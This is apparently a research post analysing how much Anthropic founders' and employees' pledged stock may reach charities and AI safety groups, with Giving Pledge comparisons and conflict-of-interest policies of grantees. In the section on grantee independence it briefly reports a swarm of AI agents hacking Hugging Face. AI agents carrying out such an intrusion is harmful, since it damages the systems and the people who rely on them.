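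If Anthropic records this expense when it hands over the matching shares, $660 million at February's price of about $22 would be some 29 million shares, or about 5% of the roughly 560 million it would owe on all the pledges. The price was probably lower for part of the period, which would mean more shares, but even at half the price the proportion would be about 10%. If Anthropic instead records the expense when an employee makes a binding pledge, even less of the match may have reached the DAFs.

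The table traces the money as far as public figures allow. The amounts are based on different share prices, so dividing one by another would give a misleading conversion rate.

| Stage | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stock pledged by employees | 19 November 2026 | About $23B at $95 a share |
| Match owed on those pledges | 19 November 2026 | About $53B at $95 a share |
| Match recorded as an expense | October 2025 to March 2026 | Over $660M |
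| Shares sold by DAFs in the tender offer | Early 2026 | About $250M |
| Grants from DAFs to charities | To late November 2026 | No public total |
| Grants from DAFs to AI safety groups | To late November 2026 | No public total |

Counting shares instead of dollars allows a comparison of two of the stages. The roughly 11 million shares that DAFs sold in the tender offer are about 1.4% of the 800 million that employees and Anthropic have promised. Unless DAFs sold shares in the listing or an earlier sale, the programme's conversion rate can't be much higher than that, and it could be close to zero. This is mostly because of the restrictions on selling. Measured against the $250 million that DAFs could spend, the rate might be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

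Outsiders may not learn for years where this money goes. Private foundations have to publish their grants, but the sponsor of a donor-advised fund (DAF) doesn't have to reveal which donor suggested which grant. Manifold's *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity* (2026) shows how little public information there is. It is a play-money prediction market on how much money from Anthropic shares will have reached charities by the end of 2030. Gifts to a DAF don't count until the DAF pays a charity, and the market's creator must be able to verify each donation.

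Traders gave a 32% chance of a total below $1 billion and a 29% chance of one above $10 billion. Only 13 people had traded, and one of them warned others not to use the market for any important decision. Another guessed that the true total would be $5 billion but that the market's creator could verify only $500 million of it.

That trader seems to have made the guess in March 2026, when the combined pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff were worth very roughly $50 billion. A $5 billion total would therefore have meant converting about a tenth of the pledged money in almost five years. The shares have since risen nearly fourfold, so the same number of donated shares would now produce a much larger total.

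Anthropic has been more open about a far smaller gift. In November 2026, it pledged $50 million through 2027 to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area non-profits. Canelakes reported that the first $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, had gone to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local causes. The pledge is unrelated to the employee programme or AI safety, but it shows that a company and a DAF sponsor can publish both the amount promised and the amount paid.

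Daffy and any other sponsors could do the same for employees' donations without naming donors. They would only need to publish the total Anthropic stock they received each year, the cash they raised by selling it, and the grants they made from that cash. A total for AI safety grants would be harder to produce, because sponsors would have to decide which grants counted. Some AI safety groups may turn the money down because it comes from an AI company's staff.

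If just 5% of the pledged and matched stock went to AI safety, that share would be worth $3.3 billion at the listing price, nearly twice what all the funders on Manifund's list hoped to give in 2026.

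## The Anthropic founders' pledge and the record of earlier pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged more to charity than the rest of its staff and the matching programme combined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pledge in an essay on 26 January 2026. He, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah would each give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei gave inequality as the reason. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought rich people had an obligation to help prevent it, as Fore reported in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (2026).

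Anthropic repeated the pledge in its listing documents that October, in slightly different words. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in the company's wording, each founder had pledged to "dedicate" 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes. For someone whose fortune is nearly all Anthropic stock, the two versions are worth about the same. But "dedicate" is less strict than "give away". A founder could move shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF), consider the promise kept, and make no grants for years.

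### A pledge that grew with the share price

The founders held about 1.69 billion shares between them in October, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The table shows the paper value of those shares at different dates.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Price per share | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes estimate of $3.7B per founder | Not stated | $21B |
| February | Funding round at $380B | About $22 | About $30B |
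| October | Latest private price | About $59 | $79B |
| 18 November | Listing price | $83 | $112B |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | $151B |
| 23 November | Closing price | $87.64 | $118B |

The February figure applies October's share count to an approximate price, and is probably a little low because Anthropic has issued more shares since. Some outsiders guessed much higher at the time. Longterm Wiki put each founder's stake at 2–3% of the company, which would have made the pledge worth $43–64 billion. The October share count implies an average stake of about 1.4%, counting every share Anthropic might have to issue.

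The pledge's value nearly quadrupled between February and the listing, although the founders promised nothing more, and it could fall just as easily. A charity can therefore better judge the founders' progress by how many of the 1.35 billion shares they have given away, since that number doesn't change with the market.

Even the number of shares is slightly uncertain, because Anthropic's October filing left blank how many each founder would sell in the listing. If a founder sold some, outsiders don't know whether the pledge also covers 80% of the proceeds.

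### What the founders have left open

Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. This wording may be less worrying than it sounds, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a listing document, which gives lawyers good reason to hedge any promise that depends on seven people's future choices. Still, a mention in a prospectus doesn't make a promise enforceable. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto wasn't legally binding, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it.

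The founders can't do much yet because of a lockup that could last until 18 November 2027. Canelakes reports that it could end sooner, after Anthropic announces its results for the third quarter of 2027. A conversion rate near zero next summer would therefore be little evidence of whether they mean to keep their word, though the same rate at the end of 2028 would be much more worrying.

They also haven't chosen a vehicle. Sataua lists charities, private foundations, DAFs and other philanthropic vehicles as possibilities.

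Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company, but Anthropic's founders have little need to. Anthropic has issued a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters to a company that the seven founders own together. A founder stays in that company as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing, so they could give away 98% and still help decide how to vote the special share. A separate trust appoints most of Anthropic's board.

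For AI safety groups, the biggest unknown is which causes the founders will support. The founders' history suggests that they will take the choice seriously. According to the Associated Press, Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charities could do the most good while sharing a car to an event as doctoral students. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes close ties between the founders and effective altruism. But the movement also backs other causes, and Amodei's essay was about inequality, so these ties don't necessarily mean that the founders will fund AI safety.

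The first gift announced is for a very different cause. Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that one of the founders would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. Bessent named neither the donor nor the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). It is also unclear whether the gift counts towards the 80%. One donation is weak evidence of how the $112 billion will be given, but the seven founders have separate fortunes and may want to fund different things.

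Politics may influence the founders too. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, mocked a 2010 blog post in which Amodei weighed the death of an adult against that of an infant. Founders who expect such attacks might choose more conventional causes, or give through a DAF, which can hide who recommended a grant.

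### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is separate from the founders' pledge. The fund's shares belong to a company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas the pledge involves the founders' own shares. The two are easy to confuse because both involve huge amounts of Anthropic stock and became news again at the listing.

The fund started with 5% of Anthropic, and Anthropic's board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which puts the first trigger at $124.50. At that price, 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. The board doesn't have to add it, and the shares have not yet traded that high.

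Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that the choice also exempts the fund from publishing its tax returns and from the yearly payout rule for private foundations. Without that rule, the fund can go indefinitely without distributing anything. If the rule's 5% minimum applied to the fund's $74 billion, it would have to distribute about $3.7 billion a year, twice what AI safety funders hoped to give in 2026. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

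None of this should count as AI safety money. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The only use of the fund it has described in any detail is helping workers who lose out because of AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of what AI safety advocates do. When Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, it treated the gift as policy spending, separate from the fund.

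The fund might still make a large grant to safety researchers, and Anthropic has announced nothing that would rule this out. But estimates of future AI safety funding should count the fund as zero for now. Leaving it out lowers the popular totals considerably. TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion, excluding the founders' pledge, and the fund made up about $80 billion of that.

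### What happened to the Giving Pledge

The best-documented precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give away half of their wealth, either during their lives or in their wills. The organisers don't track what each signer has given.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate what share of their wealth signers had given away. They work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants to tax billionaires more heavily, and Collins gave away an inheritance from the Oscar Mayer meat business, according to Fortune (2025). Their politics are obvious from the first page, but they published their data and their method is simple. They divided each signer's gifts by those gifts plus the signer's remaining wealth, so someone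 who has given $30 billion and still owns $70 billion has given 30%.

By this measure, the 32 original American signers who were alive and still billionaires had given 17.8% of their combined wealth after fifteen years. Only one couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had passed 50%. Eight of the 22 American signers who had died met the pledge, and the 22 gave an average of 43% of their wealth.

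Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson for the Giving Pledge called the research "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations and said the pledge had "helped create new norms of generosity". The complaint about foundations looks wrong, because Collins and colleagues count those gifts. The Arnolds wouldn't have met the pledge otherwise, since most of their giving went to their own foundation.

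If anything, counting those gifts makes the signers' record look better than it is. Of the $206 billion that the original signers had given, about $164 billion (80%) went to private foundations and at least another $5 billion to DAFs. That leaves at most $37 billion that could have gone straight to working charities. The foundations have since passed on much of their money. Those set up by the living signers still held $120 billion in 2023, though the median one paid out 9.2% that year, nearly double the legal minimum.

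Other objections to the 17.8% figure are stronger. The signers never promised to give half by 2025, so those who plan to leave the money in their wills aren't late. The research also misses anonymous gifts and much of what donors gave through DAFs and private companies. The group of 32 leaves out seven signers or couples who fell below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away, which makes the signers' record look worse.

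The wealth of the 32 had also risen 283% since 2010, from about $237 billion to $908 billion, which enlarged the denominator. A rate of 17.8% implies gifts of roughly $197 billion, or 83% of what they owned when they signed. Much of that money came from later gains in share prices, so they couldn't have given it in 2010. But gifts of that size mean that the group gave slowly while its investments grew quickly, rather than simply breaking its word.

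Collins and colleagues value the combined wealth of all 22 deceased signers at $43.4 billion when they died, but they give $59 billion for the 14 of them who signed in 2010. Both figures can't be right if they measure the same thing. The count of eight who met the pledge is probably more reliable than the 43% average, although some estates were still unsettled and could raise the count.

### Why the Anthropic founders may differ

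The founders are younger than most Giving Pledge signers were, which gives them decades in which to put off giving, but many people expect donors who work in AI to feel more urgency. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, who signed in 2010 when Facebook was still private, are probably the closest match among the original signers. Their wealth has since grown by more than 4,000%, so they could give billions every year and still get further from having given away half of it.

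If the founders believe what they say about how soon AI will change the world, they should feel some urgency to give. But a founder who believes that also has a very demanding job for the next few years and good reason to expect Anthropic's shares to rise, both of which could delay giving.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz offer a more encouraging comparison, since they care about AI risk and hired specialists early. The Associated Press reports that Coefficient Giving, which mostly directs their money, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That is an impressive record, but even with willing donors and a good staff, it took more than a decade to direct about 7% of $112 billion. The Anthropic founders could move faster because they start with advisers and grantees that didn't exist in 2014, but they would have to move far faster to spend $112 billion before the 2040s.

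### Founders Pledge and donor-advised funds

Founders Pledge, a charity with no connection to Anthropic's founders, asks entrepreneurs to promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Its members have pledged about $12.8 billion. The promise is a legal contract, unlike the Giving Pledge, but it takes effect only when the founder gets money from a sale.

Dividing the amount paid so far by $12.8 billion would therefore give an unfairly low rate. Suppose ten founders each pledge shares worth $10 million, and two of them sell their companies and pay in full. The conversion rate is 20% of all the pledges, but 100% of the money that was due. The other eight founders haven't broken any promise. Some of their companies will fail, and those pledges will be worth nothing.

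Anthropic's founders no longer face that obstacle, because their company's shares are publicly traded and they will be able to find buyers when the lockup ends. They will probably fulfill more of their pledge than a typical member of Founders Pledge. But their pledge is not legally binding, whereas a Founders Pledge member who sells a company is contractually required to donate.

Data on DAFs cover a later stage, after donors have given up the money. American DAFs held more than $326 billion in 2024, and over a third of accounts make no grant in a given year. Sponsors prefer to quote the payout rate for all accounts together, which is usually above 20%. The overall rate can be that high even when many accounts make no grants. If 100 accounts hold $1 million each, and 20 pay out everything while 80 pay out nothing, the overall rate is 20%.

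Critics also dispute the overall rate because it can include transfers from one DAF to another. The rate depends on the denominator too. If DAFs start the year with $100, receive $40 and grant $20, the payout is 20% of the opening balance but only 14% of the money available.

A DAF holding several billion dollars is not much like either the busy accounts or the idle ones. A family with $50,000 in an account can empty it in an afternoon by giving to a hospital it already knows. An Anthropic founder with $16 billion to give, the average pledge at the listing price, would overwhelm most charities they might want to support.

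### What these rates would mean for $112 billion

The table applies the Giving Pledge rates to the Anthropic founders as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a constant share price of $83, which values the founders' whole stake at $140 billion and the pledged part at $112 billion.

| Illustration | Calculation | Given to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of wealth as living signers | 17.8% of $140B | $25B by 2041 |
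| Same share of the promise as living signers | 35.6% of $112B | $40B by 2041 |
| Same share of wealth as signers who died | 43% of $140B | $60B over the founders' lifetimes and in their wills |

The first two rows use the same evidence but differ by $15 billion. Giving Pledge signers promised half of their wealth and have given 17.8% of it, or 35.6% of what they promised. The Anthropic founders promised 80%. The second row is the better guide if a bigger promise leads people to give more, and the first is better if people give what they would have given anyway. We can't determine which is true from the Giving Pledge, because all its signers made the same minimum promise.

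All three rows count money as given once it enters a foundation or DAF, so working charities would receive less. How much they receive each year depends on the payout rate. If the founders put the whole $112 billion into foundations that paid out the legal minimum of 5%, charities would get $5.6 billion in the first year. They would get $10.3 billion at the 9.2% that the living signers' foundations paid, and $22 billion at the 20% that DAF sponsors quote. The founders would probably struggle to find enough good grants to give away $22 billion in a year.

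The amount for AI safety depends even more on speed. If a tenth of the money goes to AI safety, which is a guess, the first row's rate would provide $2.5 billion over fifteen years, or about $170 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what AI safety funders hoped to give in 2026. If the founders kept their whole promise within five years, a tenth would be $2.2 billion a year, which would more than double the field's funding. For anyone with short timelines, the difference between these two cases matters far more than whether the founders eventually reach 80%.

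### Could the pledge be binding?

Signers of a voluntary pledge can change their minds. Fore mentions 2025 reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Elon Musk, who had signed the Giving Pledge, to abandon it. Collins told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Giving Pledge needn't shut down, but its leaders should work out how it can live up to its potential now that fortunes have grown so much.

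The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a web summary of the same research, proposes a stricter "Feeney Giving Pledge", named after the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. Signers would promise to pay their fair share of taxes, give while they are alive, and let people who aren't billionaires lead the work. The pledge would still be voluntary, and the think tank asks why billionaires would agree to it when the current system gives them tax reductions, good publicity and control.

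It therefore emphasizes changing the law more, so that foundations and DAFs pass money to working charities faster. Such a rule would help with money that donors have already transferred, but it would not apply to shares that a founder still owns, and it might lead some donors to wait longer before transferring them.

A contract like the one Founders Pledge uses would cover that earlier stage. Anthropic's founders could each sign one, promising to transfer a fixed number of shares by a fixed date. But someone must be able to enforce the contract, and the present pledge names no recipient who could. The founders could name a DAF sponsor or a new foundation as the recipient and leave the choice of grants for later.

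The contract should also specify shares rather than dollars. A founder who owned $20 billion of stock and promised $16 billion in cash could not pay if the share price fell by three-quarters, but one who promised 80% of the shares could keep the promise at any price.

Buffett has shown that a donor can set strict payout terms without a new law. In 2006 he set aside $36 billion of stock, 83% of his wealth, and began giving the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining shares each year. He also required the foundation to spend all of the previous year's gift on top of its legal minimum payout, so his money couldn't pile up there. He kept some freedom to change course, and in 2024 he announced that his gifts to the foundation would stop when he died and that his children would distribute the rest.

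Buffett's schedule would be slow for a donor with short timelines. Giving away 5% of the remaining shares each year moves only about 23% of the original holding in five years and 40% in ten. At the listing price, the Anthropic founders would have given away $25 billion by the end of the fifth year on this schedule. They could keep the same design but raise the percentage. At 20% a year, they would give away about two-thirds of their shares in five years.

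The best argument against a binding schedule is that the founders may learn something important about where to give. AI is changing quickly, and a research agenda that looks promising in 2027 could be useless by 2030. A deadline might also push them to make poor grants or hand the money to whichever organisation can absorb the most. And some people who might have given generously under a voluntary pledge would refuse to sign a binding one.

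These are reasons to leave the choice of causes open, and perhaps to set a generous deadline for grants. They are much weaker reasons for founders to delay giving up ownership of the shares. A founder who has transferred shares to a DAF can still change their mind about what to fund. Transferring the shares when the lockup ends would remove the option of breaking the promise, but a founder who plans to keep it would lose little else.

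## When gifts from AI company staff compromise a grantee

Some of the groups best placed to use donations from Anthropic's founders and staff may have to refuse them. These groups test AI models or review companies' safety claims, and a review of Anthropic is less credible if Anthropic's staff paid for it. This limits how much of the donors' wealth becomes grants, even when the donors are willing to give and the lockup on their shares has ended.

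Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as its models become more capable. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic recommended that major AI developers hire independent bodies to review their safety claims, and required that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might do the reviewing, Transformer reported. A reviewer that owns no shares but gets a third of its income from these employees could lose that income by publishing something that angers them or lowers the share price.

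Gifts from a company's staff can also make a grantee's review of a rival less credible. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, according to Smith. If Anthropic's employees had supplied that money, OpenAI could have dismissed a harsh report as biased towards a competitor.

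### What grantees accept

Transformer's March 2026 article is the source for most of the policies in the table. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, and Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from Longview. Transformer disclosed both facts and still criticised Coefficient's influence on the field, but the funding is a reason for caution about how it describes either adviser.

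| Organisation | Work | Policy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models and assesses companies' risks | No money from AI companies or gifts from frontier companies' employees | November 2026 |
| Tarbell | AI journalism | No money from frontier AI companies, and currently none from their employees | March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies | March 2026 |
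| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from staff of frontier companies | March 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | No published policy on such gifts | March 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research and advocacy for halting advanced AI | No published policy on such gifts | March 2026 |

METR has become stricter about gifts from AI company staff. In an earlier fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It said its limits were generally tighter than this and that it had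 turned down donations. By November, METR was refusing all gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The words "at the direction of" appear to cover gifts that employees recommend through a donor-advised fund (DAF). The one-sentence version on METR's website doesn't mention former employees, some of whom still own a lot of shares.

METR does accept free use of AI models from the companies it assesses, and it needs their cooperation in other ways. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. Refusing donations from their staff removes one reason to assess the companies leniently, but METR would still be worse off if a company withdrew access.

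Refusing gifts also has a drawback. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and elizabethbarnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. But METR has found a wide range of other funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people at the trading firm Jane Street. A new evaluation group with no reputation would find it much harder to attract such a range of funders.

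Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. It created a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI, and people use that benchmark to compare models, including OpenAI's. This is a more direct conflict than a gift from a junior engineer, but Epoch names the companies, so readers can take the relationship into account. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI may have been just as careful as METR in private, but outsiders had no way to know that in March.

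### Which groups the money would favour

Critics also worry about the groups that Anthropic's employees won't fund. Transformer quoted a forum user who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". These donors could pay generously for technical research and for governance work that companies find acceptable, but leave out groups that want AI development to stop. Even if no donor threatened anyone, researchers would notice which projects get funded and propose more of them.

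The bias could exist even if the shares were worthless. People who think nobody should build more powerful AI are less likely to work at Anthropic, so its staff would probably prefer technical research anyway. One employee has argued that friends and colleagues influence their judgment far more than their shares do. Even if that is true, thousands of donors with similar friends and colleagues could all overlook the same projects and leave the same groups unfunded.

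However, Anthropic's staff do not all agree. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it listed, demanding a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to the crowd. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The protest makes it harder to treat money from Anthropic's employees as money from the AI safety movement as a whole.

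PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, has accused Coefficient of this bias. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, said Coefficient doesn't fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". There are some grounds for suspicion. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic early and was a non-voting observer on its board. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

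But a missing grant is weak evidence of a motive. Coefficient may think that protests achieve little, or that a campaign for a halt would hurt its other policy work. Comparing Coefficient's decisions on similar projects, some critical of Anthropic and some not, would give better evidence, but outsiders can't do this because Coefficient doesn't publish the applications it rejects.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies do. Tuna and Moskovitz have also given up their personal claim to profits from Anthropic. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quoted a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, into a non-profit in early 2025.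 Moskovitz told the newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", which someone protecting the share price would be unlikely to say.

The transfer is stronger evidence against personal greed than against bias. The couple's spokesman wouldn't name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell who controls it, whether it still holds the shares, or which causes it will fund. If the couple can influence its grants, a higher Anthropic share price still gives them more money for the causes they care about. Coefficient also hopes to advise Anthropic's newly rich employees.

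Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers conflicts among its own staff. Grant investigators must disclose close relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and Coefficient's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Staff also may not trade shares on a restricted list. The public summary has no rule about donors whose wealth depends on a company that a grantee is supposed to judge.

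Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticised effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. That knowledge is a good reason for them to fund technical research, where an engineer may spot a promising project that a professional grantmaker would miss, but a poor reason for them to choose who scrutinises their employer. Wenar seems to agree, since he also warned that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry accountable.

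### What an adviser can do

The simplest remedy is for advisers to match each donor with suitable grantees. Suppose an adviser has two clients with $1 million each, an Anthropic employee and a retired banker with no ties to AI. If METR and a training programme each need $1 million, the adviser can recommend METR to the banker and the training programme to the employee. This funds both grantees without METR breaking its rule.

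This works only if the banker chooses freely. If the employee agrees to fund the training programme on condition that the banker funds METR, the employee has arguably directed the gift to METR. The adviser also needs enough clients like the banker. As more of the field's new money comes from Anthropic, advisers should save their other donors for the groups that can't take Anthropic money, even if those donors would be happy to fund something else.

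A pooled fund is another option, because no single donor decides where the money goes. Say a fund raises $100 million, including $30 million from Anthropic's employees, and gives $2 million to an evaluation group with a budget of $10 million. The employees' proportional share of that grant is $600,000, or 6% of the group's budget. An employee who dislikes one of the group's reports can't cut off just that group.

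But the employees can stop paying into the fund. Its manager might therefore avoid a group whose next report could cost the fund $30 million a year. The manager then has the conflict of interest instead of the evaluator, and the public is less likely to see it. Pooling reduces a donor's power over each grantee, but unless the fund publishes how much of its money comes from each company's staff, it also hides the influence that remains.

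METR takes money from Longview's pooled funds. Longview's ban on AI industry money doesn't mention ordinary employees, so an AI company employee could donate to a Longview fund, and some of the money could reach METR without the employee directing it there. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Astralis, another METR supporter, avoids the problem by refusing all money from AI company employees.

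A fund that wants to accept this money could keep it in a separate account and pay evaluators only from its other money. In the example above, it would have $70 million for evaluators and any other group that needs independent funders. The separation would do little to protect evaluators' independence if the fund also relied on Anthropic's employees to pay its own staff, because the manager would still have a reason to keep those employees happy.

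Grantees can also limit how much they take from AI companies' staff, as METR once did. If every AI safety group took less than half its income from these staff, they could give no more in total than all other funders combined. Those other funders hoped to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so staff could give up to roughly that much a year. With a cap of 20%, groups would need four dollars from elsewhere for each dollar from staff, and the limit on staff giving would fall to about $460 million.

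If 5% of employees' pledged and matched stock went to AI safety, the $3.3 billion would take almost two years to give away under the 50% cap and about seven under the 20% cap. In practice it would take longer, because donors wouldn't spread their money evenly across groups. But the 20% cap protects grantees better. If Anthropic's share price halved, a group that got half its income from gifts of Anthropic shares would lose a quarter of its budget, compared with a tenth for a group at the 20% cap.

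### Charity or politics

Some donors who want to limit what AI companies do would rather support politicians than charities. DAFs and private foundations can't give to election campaigns, so shares an employee has transferred to either can no longer fund them. Much lobbying happens through 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, which can lobby freely, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible. A commenter on METR's fundraising appeal pointed out that many grantmakers can give only or mainly to charities, which could make 501(c)(4)s a better use of an individual's money.

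Anthropic's matching programme, by contrast, favours charitable gifts over political ones. Suppose an employee has $100 of shares and would pay 35% of the proceeds in tax if they sold them (a rough assumption). The last column of the table shows how much more good a dollar given to politics must do than a dollar given to charity for the two gifts to do equal good.

| Match on the shares | Given to charity | Left for politics after tax | Value a political dollar needs |
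|---|---|---|---|
| Three to one | $400 | $65 | 6.2 times |
| One to one | $200 | $65 | 3.1 times |
| None | $100 | $65 | 1.5 times |

The tax deduction for charitable gifts would raise all three figures. An early employee therefore needs to be very confident in a campaign to give up the match for it, but much less confident to give it shares that Anthropic wouldn't match anyway. One Anthropic employee who made a binding pledge of half their shares has since written that the pledge may have been a mistake, because political giving might be worth more than the match and the tax advantages.

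Political gifts from Anthropic's employees have been small so far. According to Transformer, by March 2026 they had given $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns, including those of Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. The employees' charitable pledges, before any match, are more than 50,000 times as large. Legal limits on gifts to candidates explain some of the difference, though donors can give unlimited amounts to independent political groups. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than he earned that year, to Bores, to Wiener and to other political work on AI safety.

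Political donations from Anthropic's staff also create a conflict of interest, because the politicians who receive them may write the rules for Anthropic. But campaigns have to name their larger donors, so voters can see that a candidate took money from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gives to an evaluation group through a donor-advised fund (DAF), the public may never find out.

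## Do advisers tell donors to give quickly?

Coefficient Giving is spending Good Ventures' money faster, mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. In July 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, publicly advised other donors to spend faster too, though his reason was that he expects much more money to arrive, so the best funding gaps open today may soon close. Most other advisers have published nothing about how fast their clients should give.

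### Three reasons to hurry

The argument from short timelines is that a grant is wasted if the events it was meant to influence have already happened. If a donor sees a 30% chance that a 2029 grant will come too late, a dollar granted then is worth 70 cents granted today, before counting any investment gain. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy, gives a more optimistic version in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the transcript of a July 2026 discussion with Berger. He argues that if AI makes everyone rich within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charity afterwards.

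Berger's argument for giving quickly is that if other donors fund the best projects in 2027, someone who gives in 2028 has to choose from what is left. This is a good reason for people with cash to give now. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic's employees, because they are the donors everyone else is trying to give before. One employee can still give before the others, but it is impossible for all of them to do so.

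Organisations also need time to grow. A research group that receives $10 million has to find and train people before it can turn the money into research. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. The Associated Press reports that many recipients need a phone, which costs about $15, so the charity raised investment this year to build a larger supply chain. Slow growth is a reason to promise money early, but not necessarily to pay it all early. A firm three-year commitment lets a group hire now even if most of the cash comes later.

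These reasons can lead to different plans. Suppose a donor has $3 million in December 2026. If they care only about getting ahead of other donors, they should give it all before the lockup on Anthropic's shares ends in the spring, even if transformative AI is thirty years away. If they care only about short timelines, they can take until the year they expect transformative AI to give the money, but should choose projects that will produce results before then. If they mostly want to help one group grow, giving it $1 million a year for three years may be best.

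### Coefficient's acceleration in 2026

In its September 2026 statement, Coefficient Giving puts shorter timelines first and the expected wave of new donors second. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The grantmaking head had also shifted toward that view after seeing better models, coding agents and AI companies' fast-growing revenue.

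The writer was uncertain about these forecasts and thought most of the work was worth doing even if AI takes much longer. One Coefficient team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and fund work suited to a range of timelines.

Coefficient would probably be speeding up even without short AI timelines. This year it is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, where timelines are a less obvious reason to hurry. The Associated Press reports that when Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work".

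AI safety has still grown very fast. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. August was not a typical month, since the other eleven will average about $59 million if the year's total is $1 billion.

Funders also commit money before they pay it. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If Coefficient pays each grant in equal yearly amounts, about $58 million of the $138 million will arrive in the first year. Much of the $1 billion may therefore reach grantees in 2027 or later. The delay is fine for a group that needs the promise in order to hire, but the $1 billion doesn't measure how much AI safety groups can spend in 2026.

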